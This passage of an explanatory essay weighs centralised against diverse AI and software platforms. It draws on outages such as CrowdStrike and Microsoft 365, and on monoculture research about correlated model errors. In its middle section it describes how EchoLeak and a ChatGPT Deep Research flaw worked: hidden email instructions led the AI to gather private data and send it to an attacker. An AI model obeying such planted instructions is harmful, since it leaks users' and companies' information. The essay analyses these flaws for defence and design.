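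Hosting companies could provide some of the missing oversight. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting providers. These providers could warn their customers or change unsafe default settings, but they could not do the same for computers in people's homes.

Monitoring is harder to replace. Anthropic could search its transcripts for break-ins because it had them all in one place, which it could not do if the records were on hundreds of thousands of private computers. FitzGerald sees a benefit in users being able to rotate between developers, because no developer then builds up a complete picture of a person's life. But rotation may also prevent any developer from seeing enough of a fraud to recognise it.

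Central monitoring can also fail, as Anthropic's slow discovery of the false police tip showed, and Kapoor and colleagues are right that a platform can use its records against its users. But they overstate their case when they call agent advocates, with suitable safety rules, a "pareto improvement" on the default path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. A taxi firm flooded with bookings from untraceable agents would be worse off unless the proposed credentials worked very well.

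A small company could combine some advantages of both approaches by selling an agent that updates itself but keeps the user's memories and logs on the user's machine. Users would have to trust the company not to misuse the updates, though they could still take their data to a competitor. The agent could also offer to report suspected prompt injections to a shared service, with private details removed. Victims would have good reason to turn on reporting, but anyone using the agent for fraud would leave it off.

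## What happens when a widely used platform fails

A central update can repair or break millions of computers within hours. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

### An update that was live for 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new things to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one of these files required Falcon to check 21 values, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory it wasn't allowed to access. Because Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, the error crashed the whole computer instead of just one program. When the computer restarted, it loaded the same file and crashed again.

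Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* explains that CrowdStrike relied on tests it had run in March when it released the update. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million devices had crashed, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows devices, but it did more damage than that share suggests because many of the devices belonged to large organisations that other people depend on. Airlines could not run normal schedules, television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments (The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*).

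Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed before they could download a correction, so someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon to come back online.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages. If the first stage had reached 1% of the affected devices, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release.

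### EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed centrally

Central control worked much better with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's information by emailing an employee instructions to Copilot that looked like ordinary business text. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to read the email, Copilot could collect sensitive material from the employee's messages and files and send it to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

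According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a flaw in Microsoft Copilot allowed the first known case of prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

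Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public learned of it in June. Customers did not have to install anything, so none stayed exposed because they forgot to update.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, but outsiders can't easily check this, and a victim might have noticed only a broken image. Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw after Aim Security reported it. During that time, Copilot's customers were safe from it only if no criminal had found it too.

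A similar flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research search the inbox and send private information to an attacker. The information was sent from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's security software might have had no record of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There were no publicly known victims. As with Copilot, customers depended on the vendor to fix the flaw and to find out whether anyone had exploited it.

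### PHP, which nobody could update for everyone

In October 2026, AI agents helped a coalition led by OpenAI find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update them immediately, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

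Governments and companies around the world took websites offline on October 21 (Scribner, 2026, *Black October*). The internet company Cloudflare soon reported millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*).

PHP's developers could publish a corrected version, but each website operator or hosting company had to install it. A flaw in PHP put as many people at risk as a flaw in a dominant platform would, but no company could repair every copy. Popular open-weight models and agents such as OpenClaw have the same weakness, and the low update rates that Xu and colleagues found on exposed Ollama servers suggest that a flaw in them could go unrepaired for a long time.

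### The outages of November 2026

Repairing the PHP flaws seems to have caused at least one serious outage. On November 17, an internal US National Security Agency network for classified communications went down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched them. The network appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

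The NSA's outage came at the end of a bad week for large computer systems. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list several others:

- Microsoft 365 suffered a worldwide outage that interrupted email and other workplace tools.
- A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network on November 13 stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
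- A software bug delayed transactions at JPMorgan Chase on November 16.
- An internal update at Apple temporarily disrupted the App Store and Apple Music on November 17.

United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had technical problems. The government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and the companies gave different causes. Unrelated failures sometimes happen in the same week, though many people on social media suspected a connection. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system that month in a separate incident.

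AI also appears to have played a limited part in the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI, which had helped find the flaws that the agency's staff were patching.

That indirect connection could become more important as AI finds more flaws that need urgent patches. Suppose each urgent patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an important system. An organisation that installs 50 in a year would have about a 5% chance of at least one failure. Waiting would allow more time for testing, but attackers can study a published patch to learn what it repairs and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

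### How backup servers made the Microsoft outage worse

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the Microsoft 365 outage to a hidden defect that a July update introduced in the gateway servers that connect people to their email. Microsoft had tested the update under heavy load, but mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

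On November 12, maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft could normally handle all three at once, but this time the extra load triggered the defect, and some servers stopped responding. The system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which had the same defect and were now under more load. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

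Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a bad update couldn't quickly remove the July update, which was several months old, so its engineers had to write a new one. Email was down for almost 24 hours, although no messages were lost, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Releasing the July update in stages would probably not have prevented the outage, because the defect appeared only when the whole system was unusually busy.

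Besides Copilot, the outage affected Defender, Purview and Intune, which companies use to detect attacks, protect sensitive data and manage devices. A company that used these tools to supervise its AI agents could have lost some of that supervision at the same time as its email.

Designers of agents have to decide what an agent should do when its supervision fails but the agent itself still works. An agent that stops whenever its safety check is unavailable turns a fault in the check into an outage, but one that carries on may make mistakes that nobody notices. Stopping is clearly better for an agent that is buying a T-shirt. A hospital that relied on an agent to order medicine would need staff who could take over if it stopped.

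### One platform or ten

Suppose everyone uses the same platform, and it has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a serious failure in any year. Each user then has a 1% chance of being affected that year, but because use is concentrated on one platform, a failure would affect all of them at once.

Now divide the users equally among ten platforms, each with its own 1% chance of failure. The average user is no safer. Some failure somewhere becomes much more likely, at about 9.6% a year, but each one affects only a tenth of the users. For at least half of all users to be affected, five or more platforms must fail in the same year. There are 252 ways to choose five platforms out of ten, so the chance that exactly five fail is:

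252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

Including cases with six or more failures adds less than 1% to this figure. The total is about 2 in 100 million, roughly 400,000 times lower than with one platform. This total still overstates the danger because it counts failures that happen months apart.

The advantage mostly disappears if all ten platforms depend on the same AI model. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of failing, and every platform fails when it does. The chance that at least half of users are affected rises to 0.5%, about 200,000 times higher than before. Adding more platforms would hardly reduce that chance.

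| Arrangement | Average user's yearly risk | Chance that at least half of users are affected | Chance that everyone is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent platforms | 1% | About 2 in 100 million | Almost zero |
| Ten platforms that all use one model | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ten platforms, five on each of two models | 1.5% | 1% | 1 in 40,000 |

The last row assumes that the two models fail independently. Adding a second model then makes it more likely that half of users lose service, because either model's failure would cause this, but much less likely that all users do. If platforms could switch immediately to whichever model still worked, a model failure would cause an outage only when both models failed at the same time.

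The calculation also assumes that small platforms are as reliable as large ones, which may be wrong because a company like Google can afford more security specialists than a small developer. If each of the ten platforms had a 3% chance of failure instead of 1%, the average user would be three times as likely to be affected by a failure as with the single platform. The chance that half of users were affected would still be only about 5 in a million. Someone choosing a phone might reasonably prefer the large platform, while a government worried about a national emergency might prefer the ten smaller ones.

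Phones may already have a shared layer like the one in the example, since Siri AI and Google's assistant both depend on Gemini technology. But Apple runs its versions separately and partly on its own servers, so an outage at Google would not necessarily stop Siri. A weakness in the underlying model would be more likely to affect both assistants.

### The warning about Windows

The security researchers Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Windows was itself a danger. By one estimate, Windows accounted for 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, could therefore spread more easily, since its next target probably ran Windows too.

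Geer and colleagues compared this to a monoculture, a single crop that one disease can destroy. They also distinguished redundancy from diversity, because a backup copy protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but has the same design flaws as the original. Microsoft's gateways failed this way in 2026, as one server after another took on traffic and encountered the same defect.

The 2003 paper based its argument on market share and recent worms, and included no experiment or comparison to show how much safer a more diverse market would be. The trade group that published it had campaigned against Microsoft during the antitrust case, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

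The CrowdStrike outage supports part of their case, because the faulty file did not crash Macs or Linux computers. But it also suggests that market share is too narrow a measure. CrowdStrike had a far smaller market share than Microsoft, yet the outage disrupted several industries because important organisations in each used its software.

### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

A shared system can cause harm even if it never breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simplified labour market. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, imperfectly, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

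If two firms use the same algorithm to hire from the same candidates, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If each firm ranks the candidates itself, the second firm usually gets its own first choice, who can be a better hire on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under certain conditions, each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire weaker candidates than if both had relied on their own judgement.

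This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is limited. A nearly perfect algorithm would find the two best candidates, and sharing it would do no harm. The result is also a theorem about a model, not a measurement of real companies. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

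Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate some of the dangers. A common objection is that if all employers use the same algorithm, anyone it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left out whether the firms use one algorithm or many. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct. They accept that separate algorithms have the advantage of bringing in more information, though a well-designed combination of them could do as well.

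The reply about jobs doesn't apply to outages. A job that one candidate loses stays open for someone else, but a phone that stops working doesn't make another phone work, so a shared fault can increase the total number of people affected. The point about finding and correcting faults applies better, as Anthropic's search of its transcripts and Microsoft's repair of Copilot showed.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

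Using models from several companies protects users only if those models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

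Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings themselves had been random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the difference is desirable, since competent employers should agree that certain applicants are unsuitable. The result doesn't show how many good applicants the models excluded.

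Forecasting studies found even closer agreement. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model predict the answers to the same questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.68, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

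10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Ten copies were therefore worth little more than one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which could have affected the correlations.

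But models can also make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, while each model has a 60% chance of getting each of the others right. Each model still scores 80%, but they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, even though neither influences the other.

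In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, taking each question's difficulty into account. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models even agreed slightly less than expected. But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, questions about it will look hard, and the analysis will miss a real monoculture. OpenAI's models, for example, appeared unrelated when analysed alone, and their similarity emerged only after other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explain the agreement among the closed models in the data.

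This research also provides little evidence about outages, since two models can give the same wrong answer to a history question while running in different data centres with different software. It does not measure how often a prompt injection that works on one model works on another.

Errors that models share matter to companies that use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders gave weaker models too much credit, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A safety check could miss an agent's mistakes for the same reason. Giving the checker different information can help. Google tries to do this in Chrome by keeping web pages away from the model that reviews the agent's actions.

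### When concentration makes people safer

Concentration helps most when harm builds up gradually and the company can repair its product remotely. Suppose a flaw harms 0.1% of exposed users each day. A large company that fixes it for everyone in three days limits the harm to about 0.3% of its users. If ten smaller companies have the same flaw and take a month to fix it, about 3% of their users are harmed. Prompt injection often fits this pattern because attackers need time to find victims, so users may well be safer with a large company that responds quickly.

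The smaller companies do better when the damage is immediate and comes from something they don't share. CrowdStrike couldn't undo its mistake centrally because the crashed computers couldn't receive the correction. An order to halt every agent would have a similar weakness, because an official or engineer who sent it by mistake would cause an outage.

Diversity is also more valuable when the harm grows faster than the number of people affected. If one phone in ten can't book a taxi, most of the people affected can borrow a phone or call the taxi firm. If no phone can book one, the firm's lines will be jammed, and people who urgently need to get to hospital will have to compete with everyone else to get through.

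Deliberate attacks are harder to judge. A flaw in a platform with a billion users is worth more to a criminal than a flaw in a small one, so more people will look for it. But large companies also spend more on finding flaws before attackers do. The cases here don't show which effect is larger, because they include no comparison between large and small platforms facing similar attackers.

Platforms can keep central updates and still reduce the chance of a very large failure by releasing changes in stages, letting people do important tasks without an agent, and arranging for a second model to take over. A backup model needs regular testing, because an agent designed for one model may behave differently with another. It also needs enough spare computing power. If every platform switched to the same backup at once, the extra traffic could overwhelm it, as extra traffic overwhelmed Microsoft's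 healthy servers in November.
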